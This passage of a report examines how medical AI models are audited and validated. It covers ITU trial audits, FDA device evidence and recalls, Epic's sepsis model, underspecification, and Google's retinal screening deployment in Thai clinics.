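(The formula printed in the paper subtracts E only once, but the published results fit this version.) A value of 0 means the distortion did no harm, and higher values mean more harm.

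The error on the original pictures, E, was 0.2232, or about 22%. Elastic distortion, which warps the picture slightly, raised the average error only to 24%, with a sum of 0.7252 over the three strengths and a corruption error of 0.08. Adding a pattern of frost raised the average error to 99%, with a sum of 2.9643 and a corruption error of 0.77.

An error rate of 99% looks bizarre, since a model that guessed would be wrong only half the time. The rate is probably so high because the model could also call an image ungradable, and the auditors counted that answer as an error. They say so for the tests with added noise, and it probably applies to frost as well. But a good screening program should decline to grade a frosted photograph, since staff can then take another. The main accuracy test excluded ungradable photographs, while the robustness test counted them as failures. The same rule might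 explain why E is 22% when the main test found an error rate of 10.5%, a gap the paper doesn't explain.

The frost test has almost no relevance to a retinal camera, because the distortions came from a benchmark for everyday photographs, where frost on the lens is a real possibility. The company told the auditors that frost and fog don't occur in ophthalmology, and Oala and colleagues agree that frost is unsuitable for medical tests. They suggest more realistic distortions, such as noise that resembles dust in the camera, or blur from movement. They see their contribution as the general procedure, with medical experts choosing the distortions later.

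Even tests with realistic distortions needed a pass mark, but nobody had decided beforehand how large an increase in error was acceptable. The auditors reported "high robustness" to changes in brightness, although these changes raised the average error to 49%, more than double the original rate.

Corruption errors are also a poor way to compare models, because the formula divides by the model's own errors. If blur raises one model's error rate from 5% to 10% at every strength, and another's from 40% to 45%, their corruption errors are 0.50 and 0.11, so the less accurate model appears more robust. The benchmark's creators recommended dividing by the errors of a baseline model instead, but the auditors had only the model under test.

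### An Alzheimer's model without the difficult patients

A group of Swiss neuroscientists had built a model to recognise Alzheimer's disease from age, gender and the volumes of brain regions on MRI scans. They wanted it to give doctors a probability for each of three diagnoses: normal, mild cognitive impairment, and Alzheimer's. Doctors are most likely to want help with mild cognitive impairment, which lies between the other two.

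The model could only tell normal people from those with Alzheimer's. Its two public datasets covered 2,254 people, but the developers had left out 1,472 (65%) because their status was "mild cognitive impairment" or "other", and hadn't mentioned this in the questionnaire. After the auditors objected, the developers said they were working on including these patients, which reduced performance significantly.

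The developers also hadn't kept any data back for testing. The auditors had to retrain the model on 586 people and test it on the other 196, so they tested a retrained version rather than the developers' original. Its sensitivity was 79.1% and its specificity 81.9%. It missed 31% of Alzheimer's cases in one of the datasets and 15% in the other, which suggests that its performance could vary between hospitals. It also missed half the cases among people in their fifties, but there were only four.

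More encouragingly, the most representative explanations of the model's answers all involved the entorhinal area, a part of the brain that Alzheimer's damages early. The same kind of analysis produced only noise for the retinopathy model.

### A leukaemia model and a brighter lamp

The third model came from Munich and sorted white blood cells into 15 types, to help staff who examine blood samples for acute myeloid leukaemia. Its developers had 18,365 images of single cells from 200 people. There was no patient information that would have allowed a bias test, and no data from other hospitals.

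The auditors tested robustness on 73 images, of which the model originally classified 53 correctly. Compressing the images had little effect, but changing their brightness reduced the number of correct answers to 8 and made the model more confident in its wrong ones. The auditors considered brightness one of the most plausible changes in practice, since microscopes and lamps differ between laboratories.

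The number was 8 at all three strengths, including the mildest. Perhaps even the slightest change makes the model fail, or perhaps the test code altered the images unintentionally. Someone should have checked, because the main text of the paper describes the model as robust to most distortions. The appendix contradicts this, with an average error above 70% for 10 of the 16 distortions, compared with 27% on the original images. Even after the auditors set aside five distortions as unrealistic, six of the remaining 11 had an average error above 70%.

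### What the tests added to the paperwork

These audits support the view that testing exposes gaps that documents hide, but not every problem took a test to find. The most serious problem with the retinopathy model was that its output did not match its purpose, and a careful reader could have found this in the paperwork without running the model. The auditors found the missing Alzheimer's patients because they had the data as well as the questionnaire. Only the brightness problem required running a model on altered images.

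The auditors couldn't assess data quality because they didn't have the raw images. They also didn't examine how well the models generalise to new settings, and they left clinical evaluation to clinical studies. Some tools for explaining a model's answers didn't work with the leukaemia model's older software. The audits covered only three models, chosen because their developers were willing and able to share them, so we can't tell from them how common such faults are. Developers who volunteer are probably more careful than average, so the faults may well be more common elsewhere.

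### The second round and the checklist

The Focus Group planned a larger second round. ITU's *ML4H trial audits–Iteration 2.0 Playbook* (2022) describes eight-person audit teams, with two experts each in AI, medicine, regulation and ethics. The teams would set their criteria, score how well each model complied, and publish the results. A review of all the audits would then improve the method. ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, the group's final report, names nine topic groups that took part, in fields including malaria and snakebite. According to the report, the audits helped these groups understand their data and describe it in a standard way. That is useful for documentation, but it doesn't show a hospital whether any of the models worked.

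In 2022 the group published its checklist for manufacturers and regulators, DEL2.2, as ITU's *Good practices for health applications of machine learning*. It is about 130 pages long and covers a product's whole life, from intended use and data management to validation, monitoring after sale and decommissioning. Contributors included staff of the Danish and Singaporean medicines regulators. One stated aim is to help auditors test whether a device complies with the law, but the checklist isn't legally binding.

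According to ITU's *Overview of the FG-AI4H deliverables* (2023), the group published its checklist, DEL2.2, and approved a specification for technical tests, but it archived the audit playbook and the online platform for running audits. Documents that had not matured sufficiently would go into the archive, according to ITU's report on the closing meeting. The group seems to have found it easier to agree on what an auditor should ask than on how to run the audit.

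### Stanford's audit of two mortality models

An audit at Stanford's hospital system in 2021 and 2022 had a more practical purpose, because its results went to the people deciding whether to use the two models. Both predict which patients are likely to die within about a year, so that staff can talk with them in time about the care they want. One was built by Epic, a large maker of health record software, and the other by Stanford.

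The auditors asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within a year (two years in primary care), because waiting to see who died would have taken too long. The auditors labeled a patient high risk if the doctor answered "no", so the audit measured the models' agreement with doctors, who are sometimes wrong. Some doctors could see the Stanford model's output while answering, which may have raised that model's score.

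Among cancer patients in hospital, Epic's model flagged 27% of those the doctors considered at high risk, and Stanford's flagged 89%. The auditors had set Epic's model to a high cut-off, which explains part of the difference. When Epic's model flagged someone, the doctors agreed 88% of the time.

The most worrying result concerned Hispanic or Latino patients whose race was recorded as "Other". Doctors considered 22 of these patients to be at high risk, but Epic's model flagged only 2 of them, and none of the 13 men. If the model's true sensitivity for these men were 27%, it would miss all 13 less than 2% of the time. However, the auditors compared many groups, so one or two results like this could occur by chance, and race is often recorded incorrectly. Even so, a hospital should investigate a finding like this before relying on the model.

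The audit took an average of 115 hours of work for each of the three clinical settings, spread over eight to ten months. The auditors estimated that a repeat would take about 75 hours. All ten staff members surveyed afterwards said the results on overall and subgroup performance would affect their decision to use a model. Eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to making such audits routine.

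### Missing data and small groups

Access has remained a problem in later audits. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) describes two pilots. One examined the vision system of GARMI, a care robot that should stop an exercise if an older person's face shows pain. That project was too young to audit fully because its data and models weren't accessible yet. The other pilot examined an industrial system close to going on sale, and by then some of its data and models were no longer accessible. Benbouzid and colleagues recommend starting audits early and checking first whether a system can be audited.

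More data may not solve the problem of small groups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared AI with human readers on 45,602 women, over fifty times as many people as in the retinopathy audit. Even so, 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer. For one make of X-ray machine there were only 35 cases, and the AI's sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower than the human readers', with an interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference. *Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring* tested software for another eye disease at two English sites and found no significant differences between ethnic groups. But only six of the 31 visits by Asian patients involved active disease, so the test could have missed much worse performance for them.

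*KAISEN* (2026) warns more generally that the same clean audit result can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditors looked at the wrong characteristics, or that the group was too small to reveal anything. The Aequitas band had the opposite problem. It raised an alarm about six people for whom the model had made no errors. If an audit report gave the number of diseased people in each group and an interval around each error rate, readers could spot both problems.

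Some recent work tries to find disparities without recorded patient characteristics, using software that groups patients the model treats as similar and compares error rates between the groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) concludes that this is practical and effective for checking and monitoring health models. The method might have helped with the leukaemia model, which had no patient information at all. But someone still has to work out what the patients in a group with a high error rate have in common, and the group needs enough cases to rule out chance.

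## What evidence have authorised devices come with, and how have they performed?

Trial audits cover only models that developers volunteer. There is a wider public record for products sold in the United States, because the FDA lists AI-enabled devices and publishes summaries of their applications for authorisation. Several research groups have counted what those summaries contain.

### What the American summaries contain

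Wu and colleagues published an early review in 2021 of 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised from 2015 to 2020. Stanford HAI's *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (2022), a policy brief by the same researchers, reports that 97% of the devices had only retrospective evaluations, in which the manufacturer runs the software on stored data. A prospective study follows new patients as they arrive, and none of the 54 high-risk devices had one, according to PharmaNewsIntelligence's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities*. The summaries for 45% of the 130 devices left out basic details such as the sample size.

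For 93 devices (72%), the researchers in the study found no public report of a test at more than one site. HealthITAnalytics' *FDA Evaluations of Medical AI Devices Show Limitations* adds that the number of sites was public for 41 devices, and only four of those had a single site. The number is not public for the other 89 of the 93, which may have been tested at one site or several. The number of sites matters because performance can change between hospitals. When the researchers trained models on three different datasets to detect collapsed lungs, they found that performance could drop and the gap between white and Black patients could widen.

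The FDA's list has since grown about tenfold. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, went through the public files of all 903 devices listed by the end of August 2024:

| In the public file | Devices | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 | 56% |
| An explicit statement that there was no such study | 218 | 24% |
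| Nothing either way | 180 | 20% |
| A prospective study, randomised or not | 53 | 6% |
| A figure for sensitivity | 183 | 20% |
| Study information by sex | 145 | 16% |
| Study information by age | 117 | 13% |

The figure for prospective studies is a minimum, since 259 of the 505 studies had no stated design. The figures for sex and age may be too high, because some files may include only the number of women or older people in the study, without separate results for them. Some of the 218 devices also did not need a clinical study, such as software that only sorts a radiologist's worklist and makes no diagnosis to check.

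Almost all the devices (877) reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, by showing substantial equivalence to an older product. This route doesn't always require clinical testing. The older product can be one that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

In the newest count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical trials behind every device listed by 5 December 2025 and found registered trials for 34. The main result was accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of these trials, and an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life in only three. Nine trials reported results by subgroup, three of them by race or ethnicity.

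The title claims more than the method can support. The researchers found trials through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any trial whose number the manufacturer left out. Using a shorter list of devices, Windecker and colleagues had already found 53 with prospective studies. The figure of three is somewhat more reliable, because Abulibdeh and colleagues also searched the medical literature for each device's name alongside words such as "mortality". Even if they missed nine out of ten of the studies it counts, only about 2% of devices would have one.

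### What the confidential files could change

Manufacturers can reply that a device may have been tested thoroughly even if its published summary gives little detail. FDA reviewers see the full application, and Windecker et al. and Abulibdeh et al. both accept that the agency may hold evidence it doesn't publish. The IDx-DR trial showed that careful testing before authorisation does happen.

This reply could apply to the 180 devices whose files don't mention whether there was a clinical study. If all of them had an unpublished study, the share of devices with a study would rise from 56% to 76%. But the reply doesn't apply to the 218 devices whose files state that there was no study. Even then, about a quarter of the devices reached the market without a clinical performance study, although some of them didn't need one.

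Confidential evidence is also of little use to hospitals. A hospital choosing between two chest X-ray programs needs to know how each performs on patients like its own. For four in five devices, the public file doesn't even include an overall sensitivity, so the hospital has to ask the manufacturer or run its own test.

### Why European evidence is harder to see

Nobody can do the same count for Europe. In April 2025, Windecker and colleagues wrote that there was no public list of AI devices with a CE mark and the EU's device database was not yet fully open. The manufacturer's clinical evaluation report is part of the technical documentation, which the notified body checks but the public doesn't normally see. Article 32 of the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, and most medical AI is probably in a lower class.

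Researchers have therefore had to search for published studies. *Tempering Expectations on the Medical Artificial Intelligence Revolution* cites an older survey by van Leeuwen and colleagues of 100 AI products with a CE mark, which found no peer-reviewed study of performance for 64 of them. The manufacturers of those 64 may still have given unpublished results to a notified body. Without public summaries like those for the American devices, no one can put limits on how many did.

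European guidance on evaluating medical software does not clearly require the kind of test that is missing. According to Niemiec, it asks for enough good data from the target population but doesn't specifically address testing at several sites or validation on a dataset other than the one used for training, and it isn't legally binding.

Hospitals don't necessarily fill the gap in evidence when they buy a product. Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, interviewed 55 people in and around hospitals in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. Interviewees often described purchasing as opaque and inconsistent, and even those who had taken part found the process hard to reconstruct. Goerss and colleagues also note that few independent clinical validations of AI systems exist, and recommend the online Health AI Register to readers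 looking for them.

### Recalls

Recalls give some information about what happens after authorisation. In the United States, a recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or a removal from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. They attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. Most of the others involved physical or biochemical hazards.

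Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This may be partly because many AI devices are too new to have had later recalls. Lee and colleagues allowed for this by estimating the share of devices with no recall after one year (96.6%), three years (93.5%) and five years (91.8%). The risk does seem to be highest in the first year, when manufacturers recalled about 3.4% of devices, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and under 1% a year over the two after that.

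Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from other companies.

It is tempting to conclude that more validation would have prevented the recalls, but the two groups of devices may differ in other ways. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. The raw figures again favour devices with a study:

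| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Hardware could also explain why devices without a clinical study are recalled more often. A scanner with built-in AI can overheat or have a faulty part, and a study of its diagnostic accuracy would probably not reveal either problem. If makers of such equipment also run clinical studies less often, devices without a study will have more recalls even if studies do nothing to prevent them.

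Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other factors. Devices with hardware were still recalled at 4.45 times the rate of devices without it (95% interval 1.92 to 10.66). Devices whose files didn't state whether there was a study were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with one (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52), so there may be no difference. For a typical radiology device with hardware, the model predicted a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without.

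However, the model may have adjusted for too much, because it also controlled for problems reported after sale, including wrong outputs. If poor validation causes wrong outputs that lead to recalls, controlling for those outputs removes part of the effect of poor validation from the estimate. The true association could lie anywhere between the two studies' estimates.

In a third analysis, *PROACTIVE-AI*, a system for predicting recalls, found that the number of patients in clinical trials was the strongest predictor. Its developers used Lee and colleagues' dataset, so the result adds less than they suggest when they present it as agreement between two independent methods.

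If most of the 180 devices whose files don't mention a study had good studies that were kept confidential, one might expect them to have few recalls, like the devices with published studies. But their raw recall rate was much closer to that of devices without a study. This is only a hint, because it rests on 13 recalls and the groups may contain different amounts of hardware.

A low recall rate doesn't prove that a device is safe either, because someone has to notice a fault before the manufacturer can recall the product. A program that misses patients may never attract a complaint, particularly if doctors assume those patients were hard to diagnose.

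### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the health record company Epic Systems released a model to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. The model had no FDA authorisation, so it is an example of what can happen outside device review. It calculated a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes, and hospitals could set the score that triggered an alert to staff.

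Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was only 0.63. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the counts were:

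| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was therefore 33%. It raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays, but only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already acted in many of the sepsis cases it caught. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

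The gap between the two AUCs came largely from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore learning to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't clinically meaningful. Defining sepsis this way is the same kind of mistake as using cost to measure need.

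Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected to the choice of alert threshold and pointed to the 183 patients the model could have helped. A different threshold would have changed the sensitivity and the number of alerts, but not the low AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

Later tests supported the Michigan result. When researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across several hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or multiple illnesses.

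### The second version

Epic started work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic changed its definition of sepsis to the international consensus definition. The new model uses a different statistical method, and Epic can adjust it to each hospital's past records.

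Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its results broadly agreed with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version did nearly as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

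False alarms are still a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The new model isn't reliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

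Results also depend on whether a tester counts patients or predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUC of 0.86 for the new model when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. A nurse looking at a score doesn't know whether it will be the patient's highest, so the second figure is closer to what the nurse experiences. Neither study shows whether fewer patients die when a hospital uses the model.

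### How the model spread without an outside test

The sepsis model was built into record software that hospitals already used, and hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues. An independent test requires access to patient records, an agreed definition of sepsis and staff who can do the analysis. Michigan had all three, but its results appeared about three years after the model's release.

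American law also exempts some software from device review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decisions. It must also let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

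A proprietary risk score would have trouble meeting the last condition. CITI Program, a training organisation, notes that the FDA's examples of device software include urgent alarms such as sepsis alerts. But the guidance isn't binding, and classifying an alert as a device leads to testing only if the FDA enforces the rules. In January 2026 the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

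Health care organisations kept using Epic's original sepsis model after a poor result was published. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction models, in which the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. But by Epic's own count in August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model, compared with 95 using the new one.

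## Why can a system pass technical validation and still do harm?

Epic's first sepsis model did badly when outsiders tested it on their own patients, so a proper test before release would probably have revealed the problem. It is harder to protect patients from a system that passes such a test and still harms them. This kind of failure can start with the random numbers that developers use in training.

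### Ten retinal models that differed only by chance

Training starts with random values for some or all of a model's internal settings, then adjusts the settings until the model grades the training photographs well. Different starting values lead to different finished models, many of which can get the same score on a test set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process "underspecified" when this happens.

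For example, suppose the diseased eyes in the training photographs always show both small red dots and a slight change in texture. One model may learn to detect the dots and another the texture. Both will score equally well on similar photographs, so the developer cannot tell from the scores which feature each model uses. If a new camera smooths out the texture, the model that relies on it will start missing patients.

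D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a retinal model that differed only in their random starting values at the last stage of training. They tested each version on a standard set of 3,712 examples and on 287 examples from a type of camera the models had never encountered. The models' AUCs varied more on the new camera than would be expected from the smaller test set alone (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new one.

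The researchers did the same with a model that identifies skin conditions, and tested whether its accuracy on each skin type depended on the starting values. Chance could easily explain the variation for three of the four skin types, but less easily for type IV, with 798 examples (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence, since four such tests would produce at least one result that low about 11% of the time by chance, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory. The retinal result is stronger, although a p-value doesn't measure how many more patients an unlucky choice of model would miss.

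One proposed remedy for underspecification is more testing, with "stress tests" on new cameras, new groups of patients and altered images. Underspecification is therefore mainly a problem for developers who rely on one ordinary test set, although testers can only try the cameras they have. Retraining a model also involves new random numbers, which can change how it behaves, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the stress tests each time it updates its product.

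### Equally good models, different patients

Models can also disagree about individual patients on ordinary images. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,500 models trained on five kinds of medical image. Each combination of dataset and model design had 50 models that differed only in the starting values of the last layer. The share of test cases on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

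The 50% makes the problem look worse than it is, because a case counts even if only one model disagrees with the rest. A theoretical result that Lockfisch and colleagues cite is more useful for judging its size. If the models are well calibrated as a group, two of them will disagree about as often as each one is wrong. If each model is right 90% of the time, the two would give different answers for about one patient in ten.

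Picking the best of the 50 models is also difficult. In one breast ultrasound experiment, their accuracies differed by up to 16%, but the test data were too limited to show that any model was truly better than the others. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several models together and sending a case to a human expert when they disagree. This catches doubtful cases but misses those that all 50 models get wrong in the same way.

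Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, studied deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can be fatal if doctors miss it. They had data on 6,087 patients with suspicious leg symptoms, of whom 1,146 had a clot. From the same six facts about each patient, they built five models with different techniques, and three of these had an AUC of 0.84. The counts below, worked out from the published rates, show what happens if doctors investigate everyone with a predicted risk above 2%:

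| Model (AUC 0.84) | Clots missed, of 1,146 | People correctly cleared, of 4,941 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | about 23 | about 1,530 |
| Ridge logistic regression | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network | about 206 | about 3,710 |

The three models rank patients about equally well, but their estimates near the 2% threshold differ enough that thousands of people fall above it with one model and below it with another. Ridge regression put everyone above the threshold. It estimated one patient's risk at 2.8%, while the neural network estimated 1.2% and ordinary logistic regression 1.1%, so only the ridge regression estimate would have led to further investigation.

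This is mostly a warning about the AUC. A manufacturer that tested the neural network at the 2% cut-off would immediately notice the 206 missed clots and could lower the network's cut-off. Yusufujiang and colleagues also built and tested the models on the same patients, so the exact counts would probably change with new patients.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, want manufacturers to measure this kind of disagreement and make it available to hospitals. They propose a "conflict ratio" for each person. If n₁ of the equally accurate models flag the person and n₀ do not, the ratio is

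c = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀).

If 30 of 50 models flag a patient, the conflict ratio is 20/50, or 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that a human look at such cases. They tested the method on employment, education and criminal justice data rather than patient data. It may not need much computation, since 500 simple models revealed conflicts for 48% of people in the COMPAS data, compared with 52% for a complete search that found over two million models.

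Frohnapfel and colleagues base their proposed measure on the AI Act, which asks manufacturers for information about accuracy for "specific persons". The full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so separate figures for men and women, for example, would probably satisfy it. They present their measure as one possible way to comply.

It is debatable whether this kind of disagreement is itself a harm. Every imperfect model is wrong about some patients, and an equally good replacement would be wrong about roughly as many. Doctors also disagree with each other. But a patient whose referral depended on a random number has a reasonable complaint, particularly if the manufacturer could have identified the case as doubtful and didn't.

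### Other hospitals and later years

A test also measures performance in only one place at one time. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that performance will vary because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025) cites a review of deep learning studies that tested models on outside data. Most models performed worse on that data, and in almost a quarter of the studies performance fell by more than 0.10, for example from an AUC of 0.90 to below 0.80.

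The usual safeguard is external validation, which tests a model on data from outside the place where it was developed. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) that this isn't enough, because many models use information about how a hospital works as well as about the patient's body. They write that if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

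They propose "recurring local validation" instead. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", where staff don't act on the model's predictions about current patients, and compares those predictions with what happened. The developer can use the new data to adjust the model to the hospital. Once the model is in use, the hospital repeats the test regularly to catch data drift.

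Youssef and colleagues don't estimate how long this testing would take. The Stanford auditors expected each repeat of their audit to take 75 hours. At that rate, a hospital with 20 models would need 1,500 hours to test each one once a year, which is most of a full-time job for someone who understands both statistics and medicine.

A small clinic that screens 2,000 people a year and finds disease in one in ten would need about two years to collect the 410 or so diseased patients for the retinal model's 85% test, and the camera may have changed by then. One year's 200 diseased patients would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, but not a fall to 87%. Specialists would also have to grade the photographs of people the model cleared to find the cases it missed, which is hard for a clinic that buys the program because it has no specialist.

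Testing a model while staff are using it is also harder than testing it with its output hidden from them, because if doctors act on a correct warning and prevent the illness, the warning can look like a false alarm in the records. *From bedside to bench* (2026) agrees that validation has to continue as populations and care change, but warns that validating after deployment "brings its own challenges". Adjusting the model at each hospital complicates approval, because 300 hospitals could have 300 versions, none exactly the same as the one the regulator or notified body assessed.

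Local validation is still worth the money for systems that make important decisions without a doctor checking them. For a program that only sorts a specialist's reading list, a yearly review of a sample of cases may be enough.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that answers typically took one to two weeks for pictures that looked normal. The MIT Technology Review article gives a maximum of ten weeks.

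Google's retinal model identified disease with over 90% accuracy, could in principle give a result within ten minutes, and had a CE mark. Google's researchers put it into 11 clinics and visited regularly over eight months to observe and interview the nurses.

The model was designed to reject pictures below a certain quality, because a poor picture might hide signs of disease. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. The clinics told patients with rejected pictures to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected pictures showed no disease, and spent time retaking or editing them. The software also had to upload each picture, and in several clinics the internet was slow. One nurse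 said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

In response, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected pictures alongside the patient's records, and the clinic no longer referred all these patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Beede told MIT Technology Review that when the system worked, nurses could refer people with disease immediately, and that one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own became "unstoppable" with it.

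A rough calculation shows how much the surroundings can matter. Suppose the model rejects a share r of patients and refers them all, detects a share Se of the disease among the rest, and a share a of referred patients actually go to the specialist. The share of people with disease who reach a specialist is then

a × ((1 − r) × Se + r).

With invented but plausible values of r = 20%, Se = 90% and a = 50%, only 46 of every 100 people with disease would attend. Raising the model's sensitivity to 95% would add two more people, while raising attendance from 50% to 60%, perhaps by paying bus fares, would add nine.

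*A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* concludes that the tool "actually reduced quality of care" in Thailand. That goes too far, because Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses but didn't compare the health of patients screened with and without the tool.

The model's accuracy seems to have been fine. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective Google study in Thailand's national screening programme, included 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retinal specialists who checked its results, and specificity was about 95% for both. Patients can therefore lose a day's wages because the room was too dark, even when the system does well in a prospective accuracy study in real clinics. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence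 Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, considered it an open question whether instant results make patients more likely to attend their referral.

### What a randomised trial adds

The best evidence on benefit to patients comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to screening with AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas. After 19 exclusions, the groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

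The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Screening is meant to prevent these cancers, which are often more dangerous. The study tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of the new method's rate to the old one's had to be below 1.20.

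| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
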